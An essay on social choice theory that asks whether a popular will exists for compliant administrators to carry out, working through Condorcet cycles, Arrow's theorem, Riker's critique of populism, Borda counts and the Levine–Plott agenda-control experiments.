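# Social choice theory and whether there is a popular will for government to carry out

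## The ideal of faithful execution and the argument against it

Public administration is the part of government that carries out laws. Its officials pay benefits, inspect factories, license drugs and write the detailed rules that statutes leave open, and most of them never stand for election. A familiar argument for why citizens should accept these officials' decisions is that they merely carry out what the people have already decided. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how the preferences of many people combine into a single decision, casts doubt on whether the people have decided anything, because some combinations of sensible individual preferences yield no collective preference. If the people have decided nothing, an official who adds nothing of her own is still carrying out somebody's decision, and it is fair to ask whose decision it is.

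### The transmission belt

In the simplest form of the account, voters choose representatives, representatives write statutes, and administrators apply the statutes to particular cases. Jackson (2024), in *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, calls this the transmission-belt model, citing a 1975 article by the legal scholar Richard Stewart for the phrase. Under the ideal behind this model, administration is legitimate when administrators apply the people's will, as enacted by elected bodies, without adding choices of their own. The popular will, in the fairly strong sense meant here, is a collective preference or judgement that exists independently of the procedure used to measure it, roughly as a temperature exists independently of the thermometer.

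Goodnow's *Politics and Administration* (1900), an early American work on the subject, divided the business of the state into expressing its will and executing it, and held that the will must be formulated before political action can begin. Goodnow thought the same division fitted the mental life of a self-conscious person. The comparison is natural but problematic, because a group may have no favourite among three options even when each member has ranked them and has a favourite.

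Jackson breaks the chain into four assumptions:

1. The people have a will.
2. The legislature reproduces that will.
3. The statute records it accurately.
4. Officials apply the statute straightforwardly.

Jackson calls these four assumptions "cascading fictions" and rejects them all. The ideal depends on every one of them, because if any fails, the result is something other than the people's will. Jackson says lawyers know the weaknesses of the later assumptions well but tend to take the first for granted. Her own remedy treats agencies as trustees for the public.

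The assumption about officials is weak. In a *Wake Forest Law Review* essay on administrative legitimacy, Arkush describes the older legal model of the agency as a machine without discretion, which applies law made elsewhere to particular facts. He reports that the common view is now that nobody can give administrators authority without also giving them discretion over policy. Congress has also deliberately given agencies broad discretion for about a century. American courts have a doctrine against delegating legislative power, but it requires only that Congress supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts uphold almost every delegation.

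### An executor that never disobeys

Suppose, though, that statutes were applied by an executor, human or machine, that carried out every valid instruction exactly and never refused, delayed or reinterpreted one. This is a compliant executor, and the person or body whose instructions it follows is its principal. If a gap remained between what the people want and what the government does, the executor could not be the cause, and the first three assumptions would have to be justified on their own.

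That no real civil service behaves this way is a weak objection to the exercise. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* (Ingham 2018) defends the use of an equally improbable case, an election in which every citizen and candidate behaves impeccably. Such a scenario is useful for finding out what a principle implies, and its improbability does not count against it so long as people can imagine it well enough to trust their judgement of it. The compliant executor seems to meet that condition easily.

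However, assuming that an executor is compliant does not fill gaps in its instructions. Jackson gives the example of a statute that requires officials to evaluate drugs for safety and effectiveness but offers little guidance on how much extra risk a marginal gain in efficacy would justify. Until someone settles that, a compliant executor has no exact instruction to follow. So the thought experiment must also assume either that the instructions are detailed enough to decide the case or that the executor asks its principal. Either way, someone above the executor makes the value judgement, as the ideal requires.

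The remaining question is whether the people have a will at all. Jackson's case against this is mostly empirical. Many voters go by party alone, most know little about most policy proposals, and survey answers change when someone rewords the question. The President and Congress both claim that election results gave them mandates for particular policies, yet they disagree about policy. These are good points, but a defender of the ideal can respond by proposing to inform voters, ask better questions and allow more time for deliberation. The argument from social choice theory is harder for the defender to answer because it applies even if these reforms achieve everything they could. There may be no collective preference even when every voter has a complete, settled and sincere ranking of the options and everybody knows what the rankings are.

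### Three voters and three options

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with it. Three voters rank options A, B and C from best to worst. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C; voter 2 ranks them B, C, A; voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. A list of every voter's ranking is called a profile. The voters then decide between each pair of options by majority vote.

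| Vote | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | A | C | C | C wins, 2 to 1 |

In a majority cycle, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in one-to-one votes. There is none here, because each option loses to another.

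Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the cycle arises because a different pair of voters forms the majority each time. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. *Complexities of Majority Voting* argues more generally that when an issue presents more than two options, the majorities on different pairs of options must overlap, but quite likely no single majority shares the same preferences across all the pairs. In Condorcet's case, each voter is on the winning side twice and the losing side once, and each option wins one vote and loses one. Because of this complete symmetry, the voters' rankings give no reason to favour any of the three options.

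Schwartz concludes in *Cycles and Social Choice* that any choice from within a cycle is unstable under majority rule, because whatever the group picks, some of its members have the power to reject it for something they like more. Governments still have to choose. If A, B and C are three ways of spending a flood-defence budget, the government has to pick one before the river floods, even if the cycle remains.

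### The argument in steps

Put together, the case against the transmission-belt ideal goes as follows.

1. Execution transmits the popular will only if there is a popular will.
2. For some profiles, no acceptable rule for combining preferences yields one.
3. In those cases the outcome depends on the voting rule, on the agenda (which options come to a vote, and in what order) or on whoever holds the deciding office.
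4. So in those cases a compliant executor carries out the choice of whoever set the rule, framed the agenda or holds the office.

Ingham explains why a defender cannot make step 1 trivial by defining the popular will as whatever a fair vote produces. "The people prefer party L to party R" and "a democratic voting rule ranks L above R" are different statements. Many democratic theorists believe in democratic voting rules while rejecting all talk of a popular will, and some politicians appeal to the will of the people to dispute an election result. If the popular will is by definition the output of the vote, the vote can never fail to convey it, and the ideal reduces to the advice that officials should obey lawful enactments. That may be excellent advice, but it needs some other justification, because "this is what the people wanted" now adds nothing to "this is what the procedure produced".

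Most of the dispute is over step 2, particularly the word "acceptable". Condorcet's example shows only that pairwise majority voting fails for one profile. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, extends the difficulty to every rule that meets a short list of conditions. The political scientist William Riker used the theorem as the basis for his attack on populist ideas of democracy. Critics reply that real electorates rarely have cyclical preferences.

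The strength of that reply depends on what the argument is for. Ingham imagines an election with well-informed voters, honest candidates, an accurate count and a declared winner, but the voters' underlying preferences form a majority cycle. If an outcome is legitimate only when the people consider it no worse than any other available outcome, and "the people" means the majority, then nobody could have won this election legitimately, however well everyone behaved. Ingham finds this implausible and concludes that this principle of legitimacy is at fault. One conceivable case is enough for an argument against the principle, because the principle is meant to define legitimacy. But it does not come close to showing that a particular agency, enforcing a particular statute, is doing something other than what most people wanted. That claim depends heavily on how often cycles occur.

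The flood-defence budget illustrates step 3. Suppose the legislature votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The option left out of the first vote always becomes law, so the person who sets the order of voting can choose the result even if every voter votes sincerely.

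Some other rules also fail to pick a winner. If each voter names a favourite, the options get one vote each. The Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, awards every option three points. Whoever holds the casting vote then decides the result. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) notes that Riker called results like these arbitrary because a different mechanism could have picked a different winner from the same rankings, so they cannot reflect the "true" structure of the voters' preferences. He did not mean that they were random or even hard to predict.

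The inference from step 3 to step 4 is weaker than it looks. If an outcome depends on the agenda or on a casting vote, that does suggest that some identifiable person chose it, but dependence on the voting rule need not. A legislature may have adopted its rules generations ago, without knowing which side they would favour in a dispute over flood defences, and it would be odd to say that the rule's long-dead drafters chose option C. The executor then carries out a result that nobody in particular selected. This is still not carrying out the people's will, but it is much less sinister than carrying out somebody else's. The conclusion is therefore strongest where a living agenda-setter or office-holder could tell how her choice would affect the outcome.

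### Three claims that sound alike

People who use this argument often say that the popular will is an illusion, which can mean at least three things: that no such will exists, that it exists but nobody can know it, or that it exists but the instruction the executor received does not express it. Commentary on Riker shifts between the first two. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* reports him as arguing that voting cannot reveal the will of the people, "assuming that such things even exist". An Econlib piece concludes from Riker that the will of the people "simply does not exist". Dowding distinguishes the two claims and finds both in Riker: that there is no popular will, which Riker infers from Arrow's theorem, and that in any case nobody can tell whether manipulation produced a given result.

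A small change to Condorcet's profile shows how different the claims are. If voters 1 and 2 keep their rankings but voter 3 ranks the options C, B, A, then B beats both A and C by two to one, so B is a Condorcet winner. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that this makes B the popular will.

Suppose the legislature votes on A against B and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes sincerely, B becomes law. But voter 3 wants C and can get it by voting for A in the first round, because A then beats B and loses to C. Condorcet's original three voters would have cast exactly the same votes under this agenda, even though they had no popular will to conceal. An observer who has only the voting record therefore cannot tell whether a voter concealed the popular will or there was none, and this is what it means to claim that the popular will cannot be known.

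Or suppose everyone knows that B would win, but the committee that controls the agenda never lets B come to a vote. The legislature chooses between A and C, and C wins by two to one. In terms of Jackson's assumptions, the people have a will, which is common knowledge, but the legislature has failed to reproduce it in the statute. This is a much more ordinary complaint than the one about cycles, and better procedure could fix the problem. A critic who makes this complaint cannot also claim that the people had no will about the same decision.

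The compliant executor implements C in all of these cases, but an official who would rather not comply is in a different position in each. If the committee kept B off the agenda, she can point to B and say that the people wanted it. If voter 3 may have been voting strategically, she is guessing at what the people want, and so is everyone who tells her to obey because the people have spoken. If the preferences really do form a cycle, she cannot appeal to a popular will against her instructions, because A and B, like C, each lose to another option.

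## Arrow's theorem and Riker's case against populism

A defender of the popular will could blame Condorcet's cycle on pairwise majority voting and look for a better rule. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can meet five conditions at once, though most people would accept each one at first sight. Whether his proof supports Riker's case against populism depends on what Arrow ruled out.

### Arrow's five conditions

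Suppose there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more voters. A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes a profile and returns society's ranking of the options, with ties allowed. In the table, x ≻ᵢ y means that voter i ranks x above y, x ≻ y means that society ranks x above y, and x ≽ y means that society ranks x at least as high as y.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
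| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer for every possible profile of consistent rankings. | F(≻₁, …, ≻ₙ) exists for every profile |
| Social ordering | The answer is a complete ranking and never a cycle. | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Unanimity | If every voter ranks x above y, so does society. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x against y. | If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, society orders x and y the same way in both |
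| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose preferences society always follows. | There is no i such that x ≻ᵢ y implies x ≻ y for every profile and every x and y |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions, except in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "the very simplest of cases". The important exception is a choice between two options, where majority voting meets all five.

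Arrow's original 1951 list also required that an option never suffer because some voters had moved it up their rankings. According to the encyclopedia article *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, his proof used this requirement only to derive unanimity, and he later removed it. For the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow (1963) appended a commentary instead of revising the original text.

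Non-dictatorship is a very weak demand. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, points out that it forbids rule by one voter but not by two, and that it permits votes weighted by wealth. A voter is an Arrovian dictator if society's ranking always follows hers, even if she gives no orders and does not know she is a dictator. The five conditions therefore fall well short of democracy, and a democrat who also requires equality between voters only makes them harder to satisfy together.

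### A proof by shrinking groups

A group of voters is decisive if, for every pair of options x and y, society ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever anybody else thinks. The proof starts with the whole electorate, which is decisive by unanimity, and cuts the decisive group down until one voter remains. A voter who is decisive alone is a dictator.

The first step is to show that a group that prevails once will always prevail. Suppose that in some profile every member of a group G ranks x above y, every outsider ranks y above x, and society sides with G. By independence, society will side with G on x and y in any other profile that divides the voters this way. Now add a third option, z. Suppose G's members rank x above y and y above z, while the outsiders rank y above both x and z but order x and z in any way.

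- Society ranks x above y, because G prevails on that pair.
- Society ranks y above z, by unanimity.
- So society ranks x above z, because its ranking has to be transitive.

The outsiders could hold any view about x and z, and by independence, society's ranking of that pair doesn't depend on where anyone places y. So society ranks x above z whenever all of G's members do. Similar reasoning shows that G can get z ranked above y. If G's members rank the options z, x, y and the outsiders put x below both of the others, society ranks z above x by unanimity and x above y because G prevails on that pair, so it ranks z above y. Repeating these two steps with different options covers every pair, so G is decisive.

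Next, any decisive group with two or more members can be split into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Suppose the electorate has Condorcet's profile, with groups in place of his three voters: G₁ ranks the options A, B, C; G₂ ranks them B, C, A; and everybody else ranks them C, A, B. Both parts of the decisive group rank B above C, so society does too. Society must also rank A relative to B and C.

- If society ranks A above C, then G₁ has prevailed against everybody else, because nobody outside G₁ ranks A above C.
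- If it does not, then C is at least level with A. B is above C, so B is also above A. Only G₂ ranks B above A, so G₂ has prevailed against everybody else.

Either way, one part of the group has won alone, and any group that does so once is decisive. Because the number of voters is finite, repeated splitting eventually leaves a single decisive voter, which violates the non-dictatorship condition.

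The proof depends mostly on independence. A win on one pair extends to every other pair only because the rule must ignore where voters rank any other option. Mackie explains the role of each condition more loosely. On his account, unrestricted domain eliminates rules that compare options pair by pair, because some profiles make them cycle. Independence eliminates rules that award points for position, such as the Borda count, which leaves only dictatorship. His account is useful because it shows that a critic might deny either that the profiles producing cycles matter or that independence is a reasonable requirement.

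### What the theorem does not show

Any rule that meets the other conditions fails to produce a consistent ranking on at least one profile, but not necessarily on every profile. Pairwise majority voting, for example, always respects unanimity and independence, and it produces a consistent ranking on many profiles.

The economist Duncan Black found a large family of such profiles. In a single-peaked profile, the options lie along a line, say from left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of A, B and C makes Condorcet's profile single-peaked. An electorate can also have a Condorcet winner when its profile is not single-peaked. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026), which draws on a large American survey, more than 99%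 of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner. Arrow's proof does not show how often real majorities cycle, which is an empirical question.

Arrow's theorem does not make every vote arbitrary. Dowding cites the theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who agree with Riker that the results count against populism but insist that they describe the formal properties of rules, not how people behave. To draw a conclusion from the theorem about a particular government, one would have to know which rule it uses and something about how its citizens rank the options.

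### Fifty-five voters and five winners

Riker also argued that different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, even without a cycle. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, gave students the ballots of 55 voters on five choices and asked what lesson democracies should learn if reasonable methods disagree. The profile below shows how much the methods can disagree.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
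|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Five familiar rules elect five different candidates.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | A 18, B 12, C 10, D 9, E 6 | A |
| Runoff between the top two | B beats A, 37 to 18 | B |
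| Instant runoff (drop the last candidate and transfer the votes, repeatedly) | E, D and B drop out in turn; C beats A, 37 to 18 | C |
| Borda count (4 points for first place, down to 0 for last) | D 136, E 134, C 107, B 101, A 72 | D |
| Pairwise majority | E beats A 37–18, B 33–22, C 36–19 and D 28–27 | E |

The result of the instant runoff depends heavily on the order of elimination. C starts in third place with 10 votes. When E is eliminated, C gains two votes and B gains four. D then has the fewest votes and is eliminated. All nine of its supporters rank C next, so C moves from third place to first with 21. B is eliminated next, and its 16 votes also go to C.

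The American Mathematical Society column *Voting and Elections* describes a 55-voter election in which the same preferences produce five different winners under five voting methods. The example challenges the way people tend to talk about elections, as though the voters' preferences made the result inevitable and the winner were in some sense the people's choice. If the five candidates were running for president, someone who carried out the winner's orders would serve a different president under each of the five election laws, although no citizen had changed her mind.

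### Riker's argument

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker defined populism by two propositions: what the people want, as a corporate entity, ought to be social policy, and the people are free when their wishes are law (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Liberalism, as Riker used the word, requires only that elections allow citizens to remove officials. The citizens who vote to remove an official need not agree about policy or even about what was wrong with her. Dowding stresses that populism and liberalism are different interpretations of voting, not different methods. A populist will treat a vote count as an instruction, even if a liberal thinks the same count shows only who kept or lost office.

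Riker's case against populism has two parts. The first is that election results are ambiguous. If reasonable rules disagree and none is uniquely right, the outcome depends as much on the rule as on the voters, and nobody is entitled to say that it is what the people want. This is an argument against what Dowding calls the strong form of populism, which holds that there is one correct representation of the people's preferences.

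A more modest populist could give up on the correct representation of the popular will and settle for an agreed one. If our constitution prescribes the Borda count, then for our purposes the popular will is D. Voters would have to agree on more than the Borda count itself, because many of them rank only some of the candidates and the count then needs a further rule for scoring partial ballots. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compared five versions of the count on 421 American elections. But Riker's main reply was that strategic voting and agenda control leave the popular will unknowable even under an agreed rule.

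Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". If there is no popular will, nobody can have a duty to carry it out.

I find it hard to accept the argument from unknowability in this general form.

 

Gerry Mackie, Riker's most thorough critic, argues in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that Riker's case contradicts itself. To show that somebody manipulated a vote, Riker has to know what the voters really preferred, which he claims nobody can know. The possibility that some results conceal manipulation also doesn't show that all results are meaningless. Dowding accepts much of this but thinks a simpler point still holds. Voters choose among the names on the ballot, which rarely include the person they would most like to see in office, so even an honest vote reveals only their preferences among those candidates.

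The argument from ambiguity is better, but "five rules, five winners" overstates the ambiguity. Majorities of the 55 voters rank the candidates E, D, C, B, A without a cycle, so someone who believes in pairwise majority voting will say that there is a popular will and that it favours E. The five winners are also not equally plausible. A is the last choice of 37 voters and loses to every other candidate by about two to one. B loses to C, D and E. The serious contest is between D, who wins the Borda count by two points, and E, who wins the majority vote between them by one vote. Mackie adds that the common rules disagree mostly in contrived examples and tend to agree when applied to real voters' preferences.

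Still, a contest between two serious contenders is enough for Riker if no neutral principle can settle it. One of Mackie's own examples illustrates the conflict of principle. Of every 100 voters, 51 rank three options A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 14 rank them C, B, A. A majority puts A first, so A wins any pairwise vote. But 49 voters put A last, while everybody puts B first or second, and B wins the Borda count by 135 points to 102. Mackie takes this as a reason to think that people want more from a voting rule than majority support, but someone else could distrust the Borda count because the first choice of an outright majority loses under it.

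If Riker is right, a compliant executor may still have a reason to obey, but not the one in the transmission-belt ideal. Voters can dismiss her principal, and if she obeys, they know whom to hold responsible for a policy, whether or not they wanted it.

### Votes as judgements about the common good

Riker first describes populism as the belief that citizens have a general will, an objectively correct common interest that they discover by voting on what it is. Dowding points out that Riker hardly attacks this version. Riker moves straight to voting as the expression of preferences, and his argument applies to that.

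Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn took up the neglected version in 1986, as did Joshua Cohen. As Mackie reports their argument, a populist can believe that there is an independent standard of correctness and that a vote, under suitable institutions, is imperfect evidence of what meets it. She need not believe that the vote defines the general will. On this epistemic view, different voting rules are like different ways of averaging the readings of several thermometers. Slight disagreement between them doesn't mean that there is no temperature. Coleman and Ferejohn also allow that a vote may only narrow the answer to a range, and that some questions may have no correct answer, in which case an arbitrary convention will do.

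The mathematical support comes from another result of Condorcet's, the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter independently has a 60% chance of choosing the right one. A majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time. The probability approaches 100% as the electorate grows. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which people who watch the same broadcasts and belong to the same parties are unlikely to do. Mackie cites extensions to more than two options, in which the Borda count does well and even plurality voting does respectably.

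The epistemic reply shows that Riker defined populism too narrowly. As Mackie acknowledges, it does not refute Riker's argument, because a follower of Riker can grant that there is a right answer and deny that any voting rule reliably finds it. The reply is also an awkward defence of the transmission-belt ideal in particular. If the general will is a fact about the common good, and votes are fallible evidence of it, an official with better evidence could claim to serve the general will by departing from the statute. Mackie's answer to a similar problem is that authority cannot go to whoever is correct, because reasonable people disagree about who that is. That seems right, but it is an argument for respecting a fair procedure, and it would hold even if the procedure were not especially good at finding the truth.

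### Is independence a reasonable demand?

The 55-voter profile can be used to show that the Borda count violates independence. Suppose three of the nine voters who rank the candidates D, C, E, B, A come to like C a little less and change their ballots to D, E, C, B, A. No voter has changed how she ranks D against E, but E gains a point from each of the three, overtakes D by 137 to 136, and wins the Borda count.

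Critics of the Borda count consider this a defect, arguing that society's choice between D and E should not depend on what three people think of C. Defenders argue that when a voter ranks another candidate between D and E, it is some evidence that the voter sees a wider gap between them, and that a good rule should use this evidence.

Mackie sides with the defender, and thinks independence has been persuasive mainly because people confuse it with contraction consistency, which requires that a choice between two options not change when a third drops out. That requirement is plausible for one person, since somebody who prefers beer to coffee should not switch to coffee because the bar has run out of water. Arrow's condition instead concerns changes in how voters rank a fixed list of options. Mackie also cites an experiment by Todd Davies and colleagues (2006), who showed people a series of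 profiles, without mentioning any voting rule, and asked which option the group should choose. Almost all of them violated independence, and they violated contraction consistency too. This is good evidence that not everyone finds independence intuitive. It does not establish which rule should replace it, and people can have intuitions about examples that no single rule would satisfy.

Dowding tests the alternative on an example adapted from Mackie. Five members of a business school and four teetotal theologians must agree on one drink for a reception. The business school members rank beer first and coffee second. The theologians rank coffee first and beer last, behind water, tea, milk and pop. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four, but the Borda count chooses coffee by 40 points to 25, which seems kinder to the theologians. The caterer then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, which the business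 school members rank between beer and coffee and the theologians rank below beer. Beer, which the theologians do not drink, now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56.

The additional drinks had no chance of winning and did not change how anybody felt about beer or coffee. They changed the result because the Borda count measures the distance between two options by the number of options ranked between them, which depends on which options are offered as well as on how strongly people feel. So the Borda count does not reliably measure the strength of preference that pairwise voting ignores.

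A more direct way to measure strength is to ask for ratings. If each voter scores every drink from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins, adding gin to the menu doesn't change the order of the other drinks, as long as voters leave their other scores alone. Ratings are outside Arrow's framework, which admits only rankings. Suppose the five business scholars give beer 10 and coffee 8, while the four theologians give coffee 10 and beer 0. Coffee wins by 80 to 50. But if the business scholars use the whole scale and give coffee 0, beer wins by 50 to 40. The totals are meaningful only if a two-point difference represents the same strength of feeling on every ballot, and nothing on the ballot can establish that. Dowding doubts that strength of feeling is the right thing to measure. If the business scholars were alcoholics whose craving exceeded the theologians' distaste, most people would still sympathise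 with the theologians. He thinks the liberal remedy is to protect the theologians with special rights rather than look for a voting rule that better reflects their preferences.

Dropping independence helps the populist a good deal in one kind of case. Mackie imagines 99 voters ranking three options. One voter ranks them X, Y, Z, 49 rank them Z, X, Y, and 49 rank them Y, Z, X. Majorities prefer X to Y and Y to Z by 50 to 49, and Z to X by 98 to 1. This is a majority cycle, but it would be absurd to treat the three options as expressing what these people want equally well. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51. Z's victory is open to dispute because Y still beats Z by one vote, but X has no serious claim to win. Critics who say that the people have no will in such a case overlook the good reasons that can remain for rejecting some options even when there is a cycle.

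### If votes are meaningless, so is removal

Riker's liberalism also relies on elections. If election results are meaningless, it is not obvious why a result that removes an official should mean more than one that enacts a policy. Mackie (2003), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, argues that Riker's liberalism amounts to removing officials at random, and that any justification for it must appeal to the popular will or public good that Riker rejects.

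Riker had already conceded part of this, writing that voters have "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He still thought the veto worth having because it has at least the potential to prevent tyranny and make officials responsive, according to a passage in the economics blog Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021). His main defence against populist excess, however, was to maintain the constitutional limits that America inherited from the eighteenth century, according to another extract in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013).

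Dowding thinks the liberal defence survives. Results that are arbitrary in Riker's sense need not be random, so elections can discipline officials as long as those who govern badly are more likely to lose office than those who govern well. Bad officials need not lose every time, and voters need not agree on what good government is. Dowding is less impressed by Riker's claim that the American constitution contains the best institutions for this purpose.

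That defence is reasonable, but it needs more than the bare possibility of removal, as two examples from Ingham show. In one, an incumbent loses office only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred fair dice all come up six. Voters can remove her, but she has no reason to care what they think. In the other, every majority can remove any incumbent, but all the candidates belong to a privileged class and share the same policy views, which most citizens oppose, so replacing the incumbent doesn't change policy. Ingham concludes that removal gives citizens control only if policy responds to their preferences in some appropriate way, and defining "appropriate" brings back the problem of combining preferences that Riker hoped to avoid. He thinks Riker's argument, if sound, would favour direct democracy, because a majority in a citizens' assembly can block a law by voting against it, whether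 or not anyone can define a popular will.

Dowding could answer that a modest correlation between bad government and defeat requires much less than a complete ranking of policies. Most citizens can recognise corruption or a famine without agreeing about the tax code. But the choice of rule still matters. If A is the incumbent in the 55-voter election, plurality voting keeps her in office although 37 voters consider her the worst candidate, while the other four rules remove her. She would lose a two-candidate contest against any of her rivals by 37 to 18. The popular veto is therefore most dependable when there are only two candidates, but someone has to choose those candidates first.

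## Agenda control: the flying club experiment

A chair who sets the order of voting for Condorcet's three voters can choose the result, because the option introduced last always wins. With a fourth option, the chair can even get a result that every voter ranks below another option. Suppose A, B and C are again flood-defence plans, and D is plan A with a more expensive contractor, so everyone ranks D immediately below A.

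| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | D | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Voter 3 | C | A | D | B |

The chair calls three votes. C beats A with the support of voters 2 and 3, B beats C with voters 1 and 2, and D beats B with voters 1 and 3. The government signs the expensive contract, although all three voters preferred the same plan with the cheaper contractor. The chair must also be able to end the voting there, since otherwise anyone could propose going back to A and win unanimously.

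### A club chooses its aircraft

Real committees might not behave like this. Michael Levine and Charles Plott, both at the California Institute of Technology, could test this in the early 1970s because they belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet. Plott and Levine (1978) report in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

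Plott (1986) wrote more bluntly in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the agenda was meant to lead the club to the fleet one member liked best, and that no other member knew this. Nobody had tested the theory behind the agenda, and the other members' preferences were largely unknown. The club used the agenda and chose the intended fleet.

Because a meeting can't vote on a few hundred fleets two at a time, its members have to answer broader questions, each of which eliminates a whole group of fleets. The agenda-setter chooses those questions and so has a good deal of power. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, claimed that the way an agenda groups the options strongly influences what a committee chooses, and that this influence is systematic enough to model mathematically.

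To see how grouping works, suppose a club of five is choosing between a fleet of large aircraft, a fleet of small aircraft and a mix of both. Two members rank the fleets large, mixed, small; two rank them small, mixed, large; and the fifth ranks them mixed, large, small. The mixed fleet is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But suppose the chair first asks whether the club wants a uniform fleet or a mixed one. If each member votes for the side that includes her favourite, the club rejects the mixed fleet by four votes to one and then chooses large aircraft over small by three to two. If the chair had first asked whether all the aircraft should be large, the club would have said no and then chosen the mixed fleet.

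The trick depends on how members choose between groups of options. If each member had voted to avoid the fleet she liked least, the mixed fleet would have won the first vote unanimously. Plott and Levine allowed for members deciding in different ways. According to a library catalogue's summary of their article, their model treats individuals as random variables over decision rules, meaning that each member has some probability of using each rule. The designer of an agenda can therefore predict only the likely result.

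The five-member example has no majority cycle, so successful agenda control is not evidence that a group has no collective preference. Whoever buys the large aircraft, following the club's resolution exactly, is carrying out the chair's choice.

### The laboratory committees

After the meeting, some members reported their preferences in a questionnaire. Levine and Plott based a series of laboratory committees on the answers and published the results in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977). According to Plott's later account, the experimenters paid each subject a sum that depended on which option the committee chose, and did not tell subjects what the others could earn. The options were letters of the alphabet, so that opinions about aircraft could not interfere. The committees had fewer options than the club, but the agenda had the same mathematical form. The experimenters changed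 some of the preferences from the questionnaire to make the intended result somewhat harder to obtain.

They then changed the agenda while keeping the payments the same. Plott reports that this decisively demonstrated the agenda's influence, and that by 1986 researchers had tried a variety of preferences without finding an exception to the theory.

This design avoids Mackie's objection that nobody can detect manipulation without knowing what voters really want, because the experimenters paid for the subjects' preferences and so knew roughly what they were. But the objection still applies when the result is used to explain a real meeting. Plott and Levine concluded in 1978 that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental", but by 1986 Plott wrote that the question of whether the agenda caused the decision "can never be answered". He said that inferring that it did requires assuming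 that the club's members had preferences close to those in the laboratory, and that they turned preferences into votes in the same way as the subjects. More experiments can help with the first assumption, since researchers can pay subjects to have any preferences the researchers choose. He thought that how far to trust the second was unavoidably a matter of judgement. This seems right to me, and it means that the flying club itself is better as an illustration of agenda control than as proof of it.

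The early experiments severely restricted conversation. Members of real committees talk to each other, and several theories suggested that talking would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, designed a setting to encourage discussion and found that the agenda was still the predominant influence on the group's choice. Even so, Plott and Levine had claimed only that controlling the agenda can control the decision "within a range of circumstances", and they did not know the limits of that range.

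### Policies with more than one dimension

When options lie along a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the option favoured by the middle voter is a Condorcet winner, so it can't lose under an agenda of pairwise votes if people vote sincerely. But most policies differ in more than one respect. A flood-defence budget, for example, sets how much to spend on sea walls and how much on drainage. Each combination can be represented as a point on a plane, and we can assume that each voter has an ideal point and prefers points nearer to it.

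In 1967 Plott worked out when these pulls balance, so that no majority prefers any other point. If the number of voters is odd and no two have the same ideal point, the balanced point must be one voter's ideal point, and the remaining voters must form pairs who pull in exactly opposite directions. With three voters, the ideal points must lie on a straight line. If one moves slightly off the line, there is no longer a Condorcet winner. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, proved the equivalent result for a continuous electorate, in which the weight of voters pulling in any range of directions must equal the weight pulling in the opposite range. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, examined the other known conditions for a stable majority decision and found that, with several dimensions,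 even very modest differences of taste violate them. He thought that for most purposes these conditions were probably not much weaker than requiring unanimity.

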